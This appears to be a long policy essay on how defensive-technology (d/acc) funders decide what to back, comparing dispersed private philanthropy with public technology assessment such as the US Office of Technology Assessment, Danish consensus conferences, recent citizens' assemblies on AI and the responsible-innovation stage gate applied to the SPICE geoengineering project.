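Fortune (2023) quoted Buterin calling OpenAI's board of five "undemocratic and unaccountable". Most d/acc funders are run by about as few people, who don't answer to voters either. Their best defence is that no funder can stop the others, so if one makes a bad decision, another can still make a better one.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of how such a system can work without a planner in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*. He imagined a group assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. They would make slow progress if each worked alone on a separate copy, or if they all waited for a leader's orders. They would do best working in sight of one another, so that each could respond when someone else's piece made a new one fit. Scientists do something similar when they read each other's results and choose their next problem.

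Polanyi also explained how scientists keep common standards without a boss. Nobody can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge some fields near their own. These areas overlap, so a chain of competent judges connects fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. He thought attempts to steer science towards social goals would only damage it.

D/acc's funders could coordinate like this up to a point. If one announces a large grant for masks, another may see that its money would now do more for virus tests. But this requires funders to know what the others are funding. Tallinn's fund publishes a list of its grants, while the OpenAI Foundation's long delay in naming its resilience grants makes it harder for others to take them into account.

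A jigsaw puzzle also has only one correct picture. Scientists broadly share the aim of finding out how the world works, and experiments eventually expose many of their mistakes. People choosing technologies may want different outcomes, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. The citizens of Polanyi's republic are scientists, who decide among themselves how to spend other people's money. He defended this arrangement for pure science, but it is much harder to defend for equipment that someone wants to put in every classroom.

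Buterin's *Balance of power*, from December 2025, argues for keeping many independent centres of power. Buterin fears big government, big business and the mob. He argues that large organisations have always had advantages of scale, but their knowledge used to leak out as workers changed jobs and rivals copied products. Now a software company can sell its product worldwide while keeping control of how it works. Buterin therefore calls for mandatory diffusion, meaning rules that force powerful organisations to share technology or make it work with other people's. His examples include the European Union's requirement for a common charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that oblige anyone who distributes a modified program to share the code. He also suggests a tax that is higher for more closed products.

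This goes well beyond asking rich people to fund different things, and it would probably do more to spread power. But somebody has to make the diffusion mandatory. The elected European Parliament and national governments agreed on the common charger, only a state can collect the tax, and even the software licences depend on copyright law. Buterin's many centres of power would therefore need a public authority strong enough to stop one of them from taking over the others, and voters would still have to decide how that authority should use its power.

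### A coalition of good actors

In his November 2026 reply to Scott Alexander, Buterin also considers why people are drawn to plans like Plan C, in which a few safety-minded AI companies get ahead of everyone else and promise to share the benefits. He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He seems to mean that they used to look for rules their opponents could also accept, and now look for the right people to support. The change saddens him partly because he learned the older outlook from Alexander, a hero of his since his teens.

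Buterin's test, which comes from Alexander's own essays and resembles the Golden Rule, is that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every laboratory that trusts itself could follow it, and they would end up racing one another. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also expects the pressure to stay ahead to reward secrecy and shrink the group that counts as trustworthy. EconoTimes also reports his complaint that, despite the promise to share the gains, most people outside the company's own country would have no legally binding claim to them.

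Alexander replied that Buterin had misjudged his priorities. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender, just as he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army even though war is evil.

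Pace objects that Ukraine is the wrong comparison. He imagines a country where a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the government, and a militia plans to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartel would be unlikely to thank the militia. Pace's analogy seems closer to Plan C than Alexander's, because the safety-minded companies are also building the technology they fear. But Alexander is right that refusing to take part may hand the decision to somebody worse, and nobody in this debate has an answer to that without drawbacks.

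D/acc passes Buterin's test more easily than Plan C does. If every rich person paid for better masks, the world would be safer and there would be no arms race. The result is less reassuring if they each fund whatever they sincerely consider protective, since one might support a camera network, another research on dangerous viruses, and a third a project to cool the climate.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose a project would do great harm, and each of ten independent funders has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If any of them can launch it alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Ten funders are less likely than one to leave a good project without money, but they are about eight times as likely to approve a bad one by mistake.

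Nielsen wonders whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and are trivially easy to make once somebody discovers how. If there are, he thinks society's only sensible defence is not to learn them. Dispersed funding can't provide that defence, because no funder can refuse on behalf of the others. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should often defer to the group, for example by going ahead only if most of the others agree. Funders who did this for grants that could cause irreversible harm would give up some of the independence that makes the system attractive.

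### Whether the funders are really independent

Political scientists have long argued about whether competing groups can represent the public. In the 1950s, many American scholars thought they did so fairly well, because business, unions, farmers and others kept each other in check. E. E. Schattschneider disagreed in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), writing that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". He looked at directories of American pressure groups and found that business dominated them, and he estimated that about 90% of people couldn't get into the pressure-group system at all.

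Charles Lindblom's criticism carries extra weight because he once held the opposite view. In the 1960s he praised the way independent groups adjust to one another, in terms quite close to Polanyi's. By *Politics and Markets* (1977) he had concluded that business held a privileged position. Governments need companies to invest and hire, so they give companies what they want without much prompting. Business also helps shape what citizens think is worth discussing. As a result, groups compete vigorously over secondary questions but hardly ever raise the most important ones, such as who should control large companies.

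A shared outlook can defeat the purpose of having many funders. Suppose each of five funders has a 20% chance of overlooking a useful defence. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If instead half of that 20% comes from something they have in common, such as knowing no nurses, the chance rises to about 1 in 10, and adding five more funders like them would barely reduce it.

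In a 2021 study, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson examined several hundred thousand American biomedical patents and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to produce inventions concerned with women's health. The inventors worked for many competing companies and universities, and no central planner told them what to study. But most of them were men, so some useful inventions probably never appeared.

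No one seems to have mapped the connections among d/acc's funders, advisers and grantees systematically, but some are easy to find. Tallinn and Nate Soares both commented on a draft of the first d/acc essay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares helps to lead, has received money from Tallinn and from Buterin, who gave it more than $4 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. That year, Tallinn also led the first big investment in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt took part. Schmidt and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark later advised Clifford's programme for defensive start-ups. The connections extend to d/acc's critics. Nielsen wrote his notes on d/acc at the Astera Institute, a research organisation set up by the cryptocurrency founder Jed McCaleb, who has donated through the same fund as Tallinn.

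These connections don't show that anyone behaved improperly. People who care about an unusual subject tend to meet, and the leading cancer charities might be just as closely connected. The funders also disagree about important things. Buterin defends AI models that anyone can download, while many of the researchers Tallinn supports consider them dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic are also fierce competitors.

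But their disagreements are mostly about AI. Nearly all of them expect it to become extremely powerful soon, look first to technology for protection, and made their money from software, cryptocurrency or AI. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, described d/acc as something like a new name for the left-wing libertarianism of the Ethereum community. The main funders include no trade union and no health ministry from a poor country. Lindblom would probably have pointed out that the funders argue much more about which defences to buy than about whether people like them should be buying them.

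Balvi's decision to let Long Covid patients choose studies was a good exception. The patients brought knowledge from being ill that another technology founder on the committee could not have added.

### Nine polls of the same crowd

Buterin's 2023 polls illustrate how agreement can look more independent than it is. A ten-year delay in advanced AI beat monopoly all nine times. He ran the polls on three platforms and thought that getting the same result from such different sources made up for each poll's small size. He concluded that people don't trust any particular institution with so much power.

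Nielsen sympathised with the conclusion but saw "a big selection effect". Buterin's followers tend to be people who want an alternative to state-run currency, so it is no surprise that they also oppose a central body in charge of AI. Their consistent answers are therefore very weak evidence of what other people think. Polling more of his followers would have measured their views more precisely, but would not have corrected this bias.

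The polls are still useful evidence about d/acc's natural supporters, who seem willing to wait a long time for a technology rather than let one group control it. But the polls offer less support for d/acc itself. Respondents had only two options, and could not choose, for example, competition between many companies or a public body supervised by courts. Nobody asked them which technologies to accelerate. They chose a delay for everyone, which independent funders have no power to impose.

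### Cooperation across differences

The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think independence isn't enough. Their book *Plurality* (2024), written with many volunteers, defines plurality as technology that helps people cooperate across social differences. They reject both a world of isolated individuals trading with one another and one run from the centre by experts or AI systems. Both leave out the overlapping groups that people belong to, such as churches, professions and neighbourhoods.

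Weyl's ideas also overlap with Buterin's, and the two have worked together for years. In *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization* (2018), they said they shared the public's anger at "the increasing monopolization of technology for the benefit of elites", but feared that the popular responses would destroy much that was valuable, including markets and international cooperation. Plurality is therefore a criticism that d/acc's supporters should find easy to accept, more than it is an outside check on d/acc.

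Its most useful idea for d/acc is that agreement means more when it comes from people who usually disagree. Five cryptocurrency donors who like the same sensor provide little more evidence than one, but support from a donor, a nurses' union and a civil liberties group is much stronger evidence because each would have noticed different problems. A fund could require such support before paying for anything intended for people who can't avoid it. Somebody would still have to decide which differences count, and a fund that picked only friendly unions would learn nothing. But outsiders could at least see whom the fund had asked.

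After Uber arrived in Taiwan, a civic project called vTaiwan used pol.is in 2015 to find statements about the service that both its supporters and its opponents would accept, such as that passengers should have proper insurance. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. The software identified the agreement, but the rules bound drivers because the government adopted them, and a taxi driver who disliked the rules could vote against that government.

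### What many funders can and can't do

The response to Covid offers a good example of what dispersed funding does well. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, helped to start Fast Grants, which promised scientists a decision within 48 hours, while public agencies usually took months. One of its grants supported a saliva test at Yale University, and the National Basketball Association and its players' union also paid for work on the test. Yale published the method so that other laboratories could use it without buying special equipment or a licence.

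A central planner probably wouldn't have chosen basketball players to fund a virus test. A cautious official at one agency couldn't hold up the research, since several people could approve funding, and none of the funders could control who used the method because it was open. Buterin hopes that many centres of power will bring these benefits, and they justify letting private donors fund such research without asking permission.

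The funders still had no authority to put the test into use. The American drug regulator authorised it in August 2020, after reviewing evidence of how well it worked. Schools and employers could then decide whether to adopt it, subject to their own rules and the law. More donors would have given the scientists more money, but they would have had no more right to require pupils to give a saliva sample.

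## Technology assessment by public bodies and citizens

While a technology is still being designed, legislators seldom have the kind of evidence about it that the American drug regulator had about Yale's saliva test. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions, is meant to provide that evidence. The United States Congress set up an office for this in 1972, half a century before d/acc. Other countries later asked ordinary citizens to question the experts, and some researchers raised their own questions with the designers. All of these efforts faced the same problem of timing.

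### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge, who gave the dilemma its name, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people have to know about the harm while they can still change the technology. By the time they know, Collingridge wrote, control has become "costly and slow". One of his examples, recounted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), was the car. Changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but whole cities depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by this stage some groups also have an interest in keeping the technology.

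Some people, including the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, think governments should control technologies "upstream", before they are entrenched. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes and criticises Wallach. Regulators know least at this early stage, but waiting doesn't solve the problem, because many effects appear only when people use a technology. A city that postpones sewage tests until it understands all their effects may wait for ever, and people may die in an outbreak that the tests would have detected.

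The dilemma is equally awkward for people who want to go faster. Suppose an air cleaner has a fault that shows up only after three years, and replacing each machine costs $2,000. If a donor starts with one machine in each of 10 schools and doubles the number of schools every year, 80 schools have the machine when the fault appears, and replacing the machines costs $160,000. If the number grows tenfold every year, 10,000 schools have it and the bill is $20 million. Faster growth can reveal a rare fault sooner, since more people are using the machine, but it does little to speed up the discovery of a fault that takes years to develop.

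Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list his warning signs, which include long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. He also warned about self-fulfilling forecasts. Energy planners expected demand to grow and built power stations just in case, and consumers then used the extra electricity.

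By this standard, a portable air cleaner is better than one built into the walls. Supporters of d/acc would probably agree, since they already prefer small, decentralised equipment. But the standard also applies to technologies they consider purely protective, because defensive equipment can be as hard to remove as any other.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy would therefore require only some of the options under development to be easy to correct, and would accept a less flexible path in an emergency such as the search for an AIDS cure. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, because people could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a car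 in 1908. Many d/acc technologies resemble the electric car in this respect, including vaccines, which doctors have used for more than two centuries. Brain-computer interfaces are closer to the car of 1908, so a cautious funder should treat them differently from vaccines.

Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to include people who are usually left out, but Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to identify these people or give them any influence.

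### Expert advice to a legislature

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) partly because it had to vote on projects like supersonic airliners while most of the experts worked for the president's agencies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties, sat on its governing board.

A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. The staff drew up a plan and, if the board approved it, recruited an advisory panel of specialists and representatives of interested groups, such as companies, unions and environmental organisations. Staff and contractors wrote the report, and outside reviewers, often dozens, commented on the draft. The board then voted on whether to release the report. A major study could take two years. The reports normally set out several options and what each would involve, and left the choice to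 Congress.

The office depended heavily on the politicians it served. Its second director, Russell Peterson, wanted it to choose its own broad agenda. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, the board disliked this bid for independence, and he lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering the committees' requests.

Two of its studies examined technologies that had been promoted as protection. In 1983 the office reviewed research on lie detectors, which many employers used to try to catch thieves, and found little scientific support for using them to screen employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so, though unions had also campaigned for the ban, so it can't be credited to the study alone. In 1984 a paper for the office examined President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space.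 It concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. The plan's supporters were furious, and the Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. After outside experts reviewed it, the office kept it in circulation. Few of d/acc's funders have an adviser who could give them such unwelcome findings without losing the job.

The office closed in 1995. Republicans had won both houses of Congress the year before and wanted to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, could probably take over many of the office's duties. Critics also complained that the office's reports sometimes arrived after the vote. The wish for visible cuts is enough to explain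 the closure, though some of the office's defenders suspected revenge for its work on missile defence, a dispute that was by then a decade old. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment saved about $22 million a year. The federal government was spending roughly $70 billion a year on research and development, so the office had cost about three cents for every $100 of that spending. Replacements were slow to appear. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) lists 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. That is fewer than one a year, while the old office had published about 30 reports and shorter papers a year. In 2019 the auditor set up a science team and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

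The old office gave elected politicians better advice, but ordinary citizens had little part in it. A farmers' association might get a seat on an advisory panel, but a farm worker with no organisation to represent her probably wouldn't.

### Citizens who question the experts

The Danish Parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise it and to encourage public debate, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, which gave the leading role to people with no special knowledge of the subject.

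The board first appointed a planning group with differing views on the technology. It then found volunteers, at first through newspaper advertisements and later by writing to people chosen at random. From those who replied, it selected a panel that varied in age, sex, education, occupation and home region. According to *The Danish consensus conference*, the panel had 12 to 16 members and spent two weekends preparing. Its members read briefing papers, wrote the main questions and helped choose the experts to answer them.

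The conference itself lasted four days and was open to the public. In 1993, 13 citizens met at the Danish Parliament from 29 October to 1 November to discuss infertility, according to Participedia. Usually, the experts answered the panel's questions on the first day, and the citizens cross-examined them on the second. The citizens then withdrew to write a report, often working late into the night, and tried to reach agreement by discussion rather than by vote. On the last day they read the report aloud. The experts could correct factual errors but couldn't change the conclusions.

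This arrangement addresses some of the worries about expert juries in crypto funding, since the citizens write their own questions and the experts serve as witnesses, although the board still chose the subject.

Parliament didn't have to follow the reports, though it sometimes acted in line with them. After a conference on gene technology in 1987, it decided not to fund work on genetically modified animals in a new research programme. After a later conference on food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs, it allowed the process only for dried spices. These cases are weaker evidence of influence than they look, because Danish politicians were already cautious. Parliament had passed one of the world's first gene technology laws in 1986, before the first conference.

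The main evaluation, *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998), combined a postal survey of members of Parliament with long interviews and a representative poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. This design can show whether politicians knew about the reports and found them useful, but not how they would have voted without them. Joss concluded that public participation should support other decision-making, not replace it. In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) observed that few researchers had examined how the board's projects worked in practice.

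Consensus conferences also had less effect where no parliament had asked for them. In 1997, fifteen citizens near Boston took part in the first American one, on telecommunications and democracy. The political scientist David Guston evaluated it and found little sign that it had influenced policy, although the participants learned a lot.

The Danish board lost its public funding too. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* dates the board's abolition to June 2012, when a foundation that has to earn its own income took over its name and work.

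### Assessment while people are still designing

Dutch researchers, including Arie Rip and Johan Schot, developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s to get around the Collingridge dilemma. Their approach was to have users and other outsiders influence a technology's design repeatedly as it developed, rather than to predict the effects of the finished technology. Each round would reveal a little more about the effects while the design was still easy to change.

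Suppose engineers are designing a virus test for care homes. In the first workshop, nurses point out that residents with dementia won't tolerate a long nasal swab, so the engineers switch to saliva. In the second, a manager asks what happens if the test falsely reports an infection, and the team adds a quick second test. A panel might have missed both problems if it had met before there was a prototype, and could have done little about them if it had met after the factory opened.

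In the United States, Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed a related method, real-time technology assessment, in 2002. Social scientists would work alongside a research programme from the start. They would study how people responded to similar technologies in the past, map what the researchers were doing, and track changes in public opinion. They would also discuss possible futures with scientists and citizens, and report what they learned to the researchers. A centre at Arizona State University applied the approach to research on nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of molecules.

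These methods make it easier to improve a technology than to reject it. The nurses in the workshop can get a better test, but they can't decide that the care home should hire more staff instead. Genus and Stirling also find that this work has concentrated on researchers, funders and companies, with citizens as a secondary concern. Companies also have a reason to invite people who will be helpful. Still, d/acc's funders could adopt workshops like these now, because they need no new law and cost little compared with a redesign.

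### Who turned up for "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government paid for a debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Unlike the Danish panels, it was open to everybody. About 20,000 people went to some 675 meetings, and the organisers received roughly 37,000 questionnaires. In more than half of these, people said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

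But most of the people who spent an evening on the subject already had strong opinions about it. That summer, researchers at the University of East Anglia commissioned a representative survey of 1,363 people. Only 36% opposed genetically modified food, while 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Counting the questionnaires as votes would therefore have greatly exaggerated the opposition, even though far more people filled them in than answered the survey.

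The organisers had expected this problem and also recruited 77 people who hadn't been involved in the subject. They met in small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again. They began with milder views than the people at the open meetings. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also saw more possible benefits. The activists had exaggerated how much the public opposed the crops, but the public did have doubts.

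In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and said it would judge each crop separately. It agreed in principle to one type of maize, with conditions, but opposed certain beet and oilseed rape because trials had found that the way farmers sprayed them harmed wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate may have encouraged the government to be careful, but the trials had a clearer effect on the decision. Their results came out the previous October, after the debate had ended, so the public discussed the crops without the best evidence.

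### Recent assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies invite people at random to avoid self-selection, but this only partly works because most people decline. The Swiss technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva held an assembly on AI in November 2025, which the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes unusually openly. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of these were willing to attend for four days. The volunteers, about 2.5% of those invited, were more educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The organisers weighted the final draw of 40 people, which corrected much of the difference in education but less of the political difference.

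The 40 citizens made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main lecturer. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may well have wanted the funding anyway. But a university shouldn't host an assembly that considers whether it deserves more money.

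An assembly in the Liverpool region has a better record of official commitments. In March 2025, 59 residents met for four days to decide what trustworthy and beneficial use of data and AI would look like. They drafted about 80 principles, which the chair combined into 22 for them to rank. The resulting charter has 11. *The Community Charter on Data and AI* (Rempel, 2026) reports that the regional authority, a local health service board and the University of Liverpool have all ratified it. The authority promised to build the principles into its rules for handling information, and its cabinet member for innovation said at the launch that the authority had already begun to use them, according to Civic Data Cooperative's *Launching LCR Data and AI Charter* (2025).

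These are promises and a politician's description of his own authority's work, and nobody has yet identified a project that the charter stopped or changed. *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) drew on surveys, interviews and observation. Of the 31 participants who answered the final survey, 25 believed the charter would have an impact. But the evaluators saw early signs that some organisations might adopt only the parts they liked, and it was unclear who would check compliance after the organisers' funding ended in December 2025.

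The evaluation also shows how an assembly's design can influence its outcome. Before the event, one worry was that residents might want to return to decisions made only by humans. They didn't, which the evaluators attribute to the positive attitudes of the first day's speakers. The more controversial uses of AI came up only on the third day and received little discussion. Most participants became more favourable to AI, perhaps rightly, but they hadn't heard the opposing case under equal conditions.

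Snohomish County, near Seattle, held a similar assembly over three weekends in spring 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that each of the 29 members received $500 and the organisers provided childcare, which makes it easier for young working families to attend. Members had been invited to shape a technology that was already partly entrenched. They were surprised to learn that the county used AI to read licence plates and to suggest questions to emergency operators, and one asked why they were there at all.

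Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. Another, that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. With 29 voters, that is 23 votes, one too few. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says there were 40 residents, but no number of votes out of 40 comes to 79%. A high threshold makes the proposals that pass harder to dismiss, but it also lets six people block one that the other 23 support.

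Before the assembly, the organisers said they expected the county council to explain which proposals it would and wouldn't adopt, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*. This duty is useful because a council that rejects a proposal has to give a reason that voters can judge. The council formally recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but this courtesy doesn't change how the county uses AI.

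### The case against public assessment

D/acc's supporters can fairly complain that these processes are slow. The Liverpool residents met for only four days, but the project began in September 2024 and launched the charter ten months later. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report and repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fast Grants, by contrast, promised decisions within 48 hours.

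However, a city could ask residents to set limits on sewage testing before an outbreak, and laboratories could then develop new tests within those limits as quickly as they liked. Collingridge thought people could learn from past decisions of the same kind even when they knew little about the latest technology. Learning from past decisions works better for pandemics, which have a long history, than for AI, where last year's assembly may not have heard of this year's most important system.

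Interested parties can also capture an assessment. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", named after Robert Kehoe, the leading American expert on lead in the 1930s. The lead industry paid for much of his research, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A private fund can be captured in the same way, and fewer people are watching it. The usual protections are to use several funders, publish the evidence and let opponents call their own witnesses. The Danish planning groups did some of this by including people who disagreed.

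A harder complaint to answer is that these bodies are national or local, while viruses and software cross borders. The Danish board tried to address this in 2009 by having about 4,000 people in 38 countries discuss climate policy on the same day, but governments had no duty to listen, and their summit that December produced no binding treaty. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), proposes a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity's diversity, to help set the pace of advanced AI. They think the laboratories and governments would prefer a shared slowdown but don't trust their rivals to keep to it. Outside evaluators could check what each laboratory was doing, but a rival government wouldn't trust evaluators the laboratories had engaged, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible. An assembly might gain that trust, but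 it would still have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to act on its conclusions.

The last complaint is that public bodies are better at stopping technologies than building them. The Danish Parliament withheld money and restricted irradiation, and most people at Britain's open meetings wanted to keep the new crops out. People who are uncertain about a technology may be inclined to reject it, and they are rarely blamed when something useful, such as a vaccine, is never invented. But assessment doesn't always lead to refusal. The Swiss citizens asked for more research, and the Liverpool residents accepted AI on certain conditions. Stopping a technology can also be the right decision, as it was with employers' lie detectors. These bodies have built so little mainly because they weren't given the means to do so.

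### Voice without a budget

The table applies the five questions to an expert office like the OTA, a Danish consensus conference, and constructive or real-time assessment.

| | Expert office | Consensus conference | Assessment during design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | Politicians ask the question, and staff choose the method | Organisers choose the subject, and citizens write the questions | Designers, researchers and the people they invite |
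| Who allocates the money? | The legislature, which can ignore the report | Parliament, which can ignore the report | The company or research funder |
| Who is affected and can object? | Organised groups, through panels and reviews | Any citizen may be affected, but only the panel questions the experts | Invited users, while the design can still change |
| Can the choice be reversed? | The legislature can order a new study or change the law | Parliament can change its mind | Easily at first, less so after each round |
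| Who answers for mistakes? | The director, to politicians who answer to voters | The organisers, to Parliament; the citizens, to nobody | The company, to its customers and regulators |

These methods give people affected by a technology a better chance to be heard than most of d/acc's funders do. A Danish panel could call an expert to Parliament and demand an answer, while a parent who dislikes one of Tallinn's grants can only send a comment. But participants almost never control any money, and even the institutions that organised the discussions in Washington and Copenhagen couldn't protect their own budgets.

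The 1987 conference on gene technology was probably influential because citizens raised their doubts when Parliament was about to fund a research programme and could still withhold the money. A d/acc fund could hold its own conferences at the same stage, after deciding how much to spend on pandemic protection and before choosing between masks, tests and sick pay. It would have to promise a written reply to every recommendation.

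## Responsible innovation: questions asked of research funders

A research funder decides which projects get money and what conditions they must meet, so it can do more than reply to recommendations. Responsible innovation is a framework for using that power. The British social scientists Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known version in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They had worked with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of British research in those subjects.

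Valdivia and Guston (2016), in *Responsible Innovation*, place reforms of this kind between the precautionary principle, which calls for early action to prevent serious harm that is plausible but unproven, and permissionless innovation, which lets people try new things without asking first. D/acc also lies somewhere between the two, since it favours some technologies but distrusts central control.

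### Four things a funder has to do

A safety review usually covers a project's immediate risks. Stilgoe and colleagues noticed that when members of the public discussed new science, they also asked why the researchers were doing the work, who would gain from it, who was in control and what the alternatives were. Stilgoe and colleagues' framework has four dimensions for dealing with such questions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. For example, a research council planning a programme on wristbands that detect an infection before the wearer feels ill could ask who would gain from the work and what the alternatives are.

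Anticipation means asking "what if?" systematically, without predicting a single future. The council would pay for this before engineers settle the design. It might ask what happens if employers demand to see the readings, or if the sensors work badly on dark skin, and require applicants to explain how they would find out.

Reflexivity means examining your own assumptions and accepting that other people may see the problem differently. This applies to the council as much as to the applicants. If everyone on its panel designs sensors, the panel will tend to think of sickness as a shortage of data. The council could place a social scientist in the laboratory to question such assumptions as they arise, or publish its reasons for choosing the programme and invite someone to criticise them.

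For inclusion, the council would bring in people other than the usual experts, such as the cleaners and bus drivers whose employers might hand out the wristbands. It could hold focus groups, appoint lay members to its committees or convene a panel of citizens. Stilgoe and colleagues borrow tests for judging such exercises, including how early people join, how diverse they are and how serious the discussion is.

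Responsiveness means changing course because of what you have learned. For example, the council could pay in instalments and hold back the second until the wristband keeps its readings on the wearer's own device. It must also be willing to stop funding the project. Without responsiveness the rest achieves little, since a council could imagine every problem, question its own motives, listen to every cleaner and still fund the wristband unchanged.

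### A dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare

EPSRC tried much of this before the framework existed. In 2008, while preparing to invite proposals on nanotechnology for healthcare, it held a public dialogue alongside its usual consultation with researchers. Groups of roughly 20 people met twice in each of London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. They discussed several possible uses, including sensors that give early warning of disease, surfaces that kill germs, and particles that carry a drug to the part of the body that needs it.

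The participants liked technologies that would give them more control over their health, especially through prevention and early diagnosis. They were wary of "theranostics", devices that find a disease and treat it without a patient or doctor making the decision. EPSRC gave theranostics a lower priority in its call for proposals than other uses, such as targeted drug delivery.

The participants worried mainly about control, a concern that no laboratory test of a device would have revealed. They had less influence over the larger choice, because EPSRC had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology. EPSRC also weighed their views together with those of scientists, so it is hard to say exactly how much difference the participants made.

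### SPICE and the balloon that never flew

The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a harder test. It studied whether reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth, as they do after a large volcanic eruption. Most of the work took place on computers and in laboratories, but the team also wanted to fly a balloon 1 kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose. The water would not have affected the climate. A working system would have needed a balloon about 20 kilometres up.

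EPSRC, one of the project's public funders, would not release the money for the flight until the team passed a stage gate, a point at which somebody decides whether work may continue. Macnaghten chaired the independent panel, which applied five criteria:

1. The team has identified the risks of the test and made it safe.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
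4. The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as it learns more.
5. The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think of those uses.

In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the others. An ordinary safety review would therefore have let the balloon fly. Campaigners called on the government to cancel the test, and in September the funders postponed it. The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed for similar equipment. Most of the team had not known about the application at first. The laboratory and computer work continued.

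The stage gate forced the SPICE team to think about what the balloon was for, and supporters of responsible innovation often present the project as a success. But the scientists stopped the test themselves; the panel never rejected it. The patent and the campaign may have influenced the scientists' decision more than the criteria did. The patent also emerged late, although asking who stands to gain is supposed to reveal such things early.

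It also isn't clear that the public wanted the test cancelled. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at Cardiff University held workshops in which 32 people discussed SPICE at length. Nearly all were willing to let the test go ahead, although very few were fully comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. Neither this small group nor the campaigners were a representative sample.

### Thickening the Arctic ice

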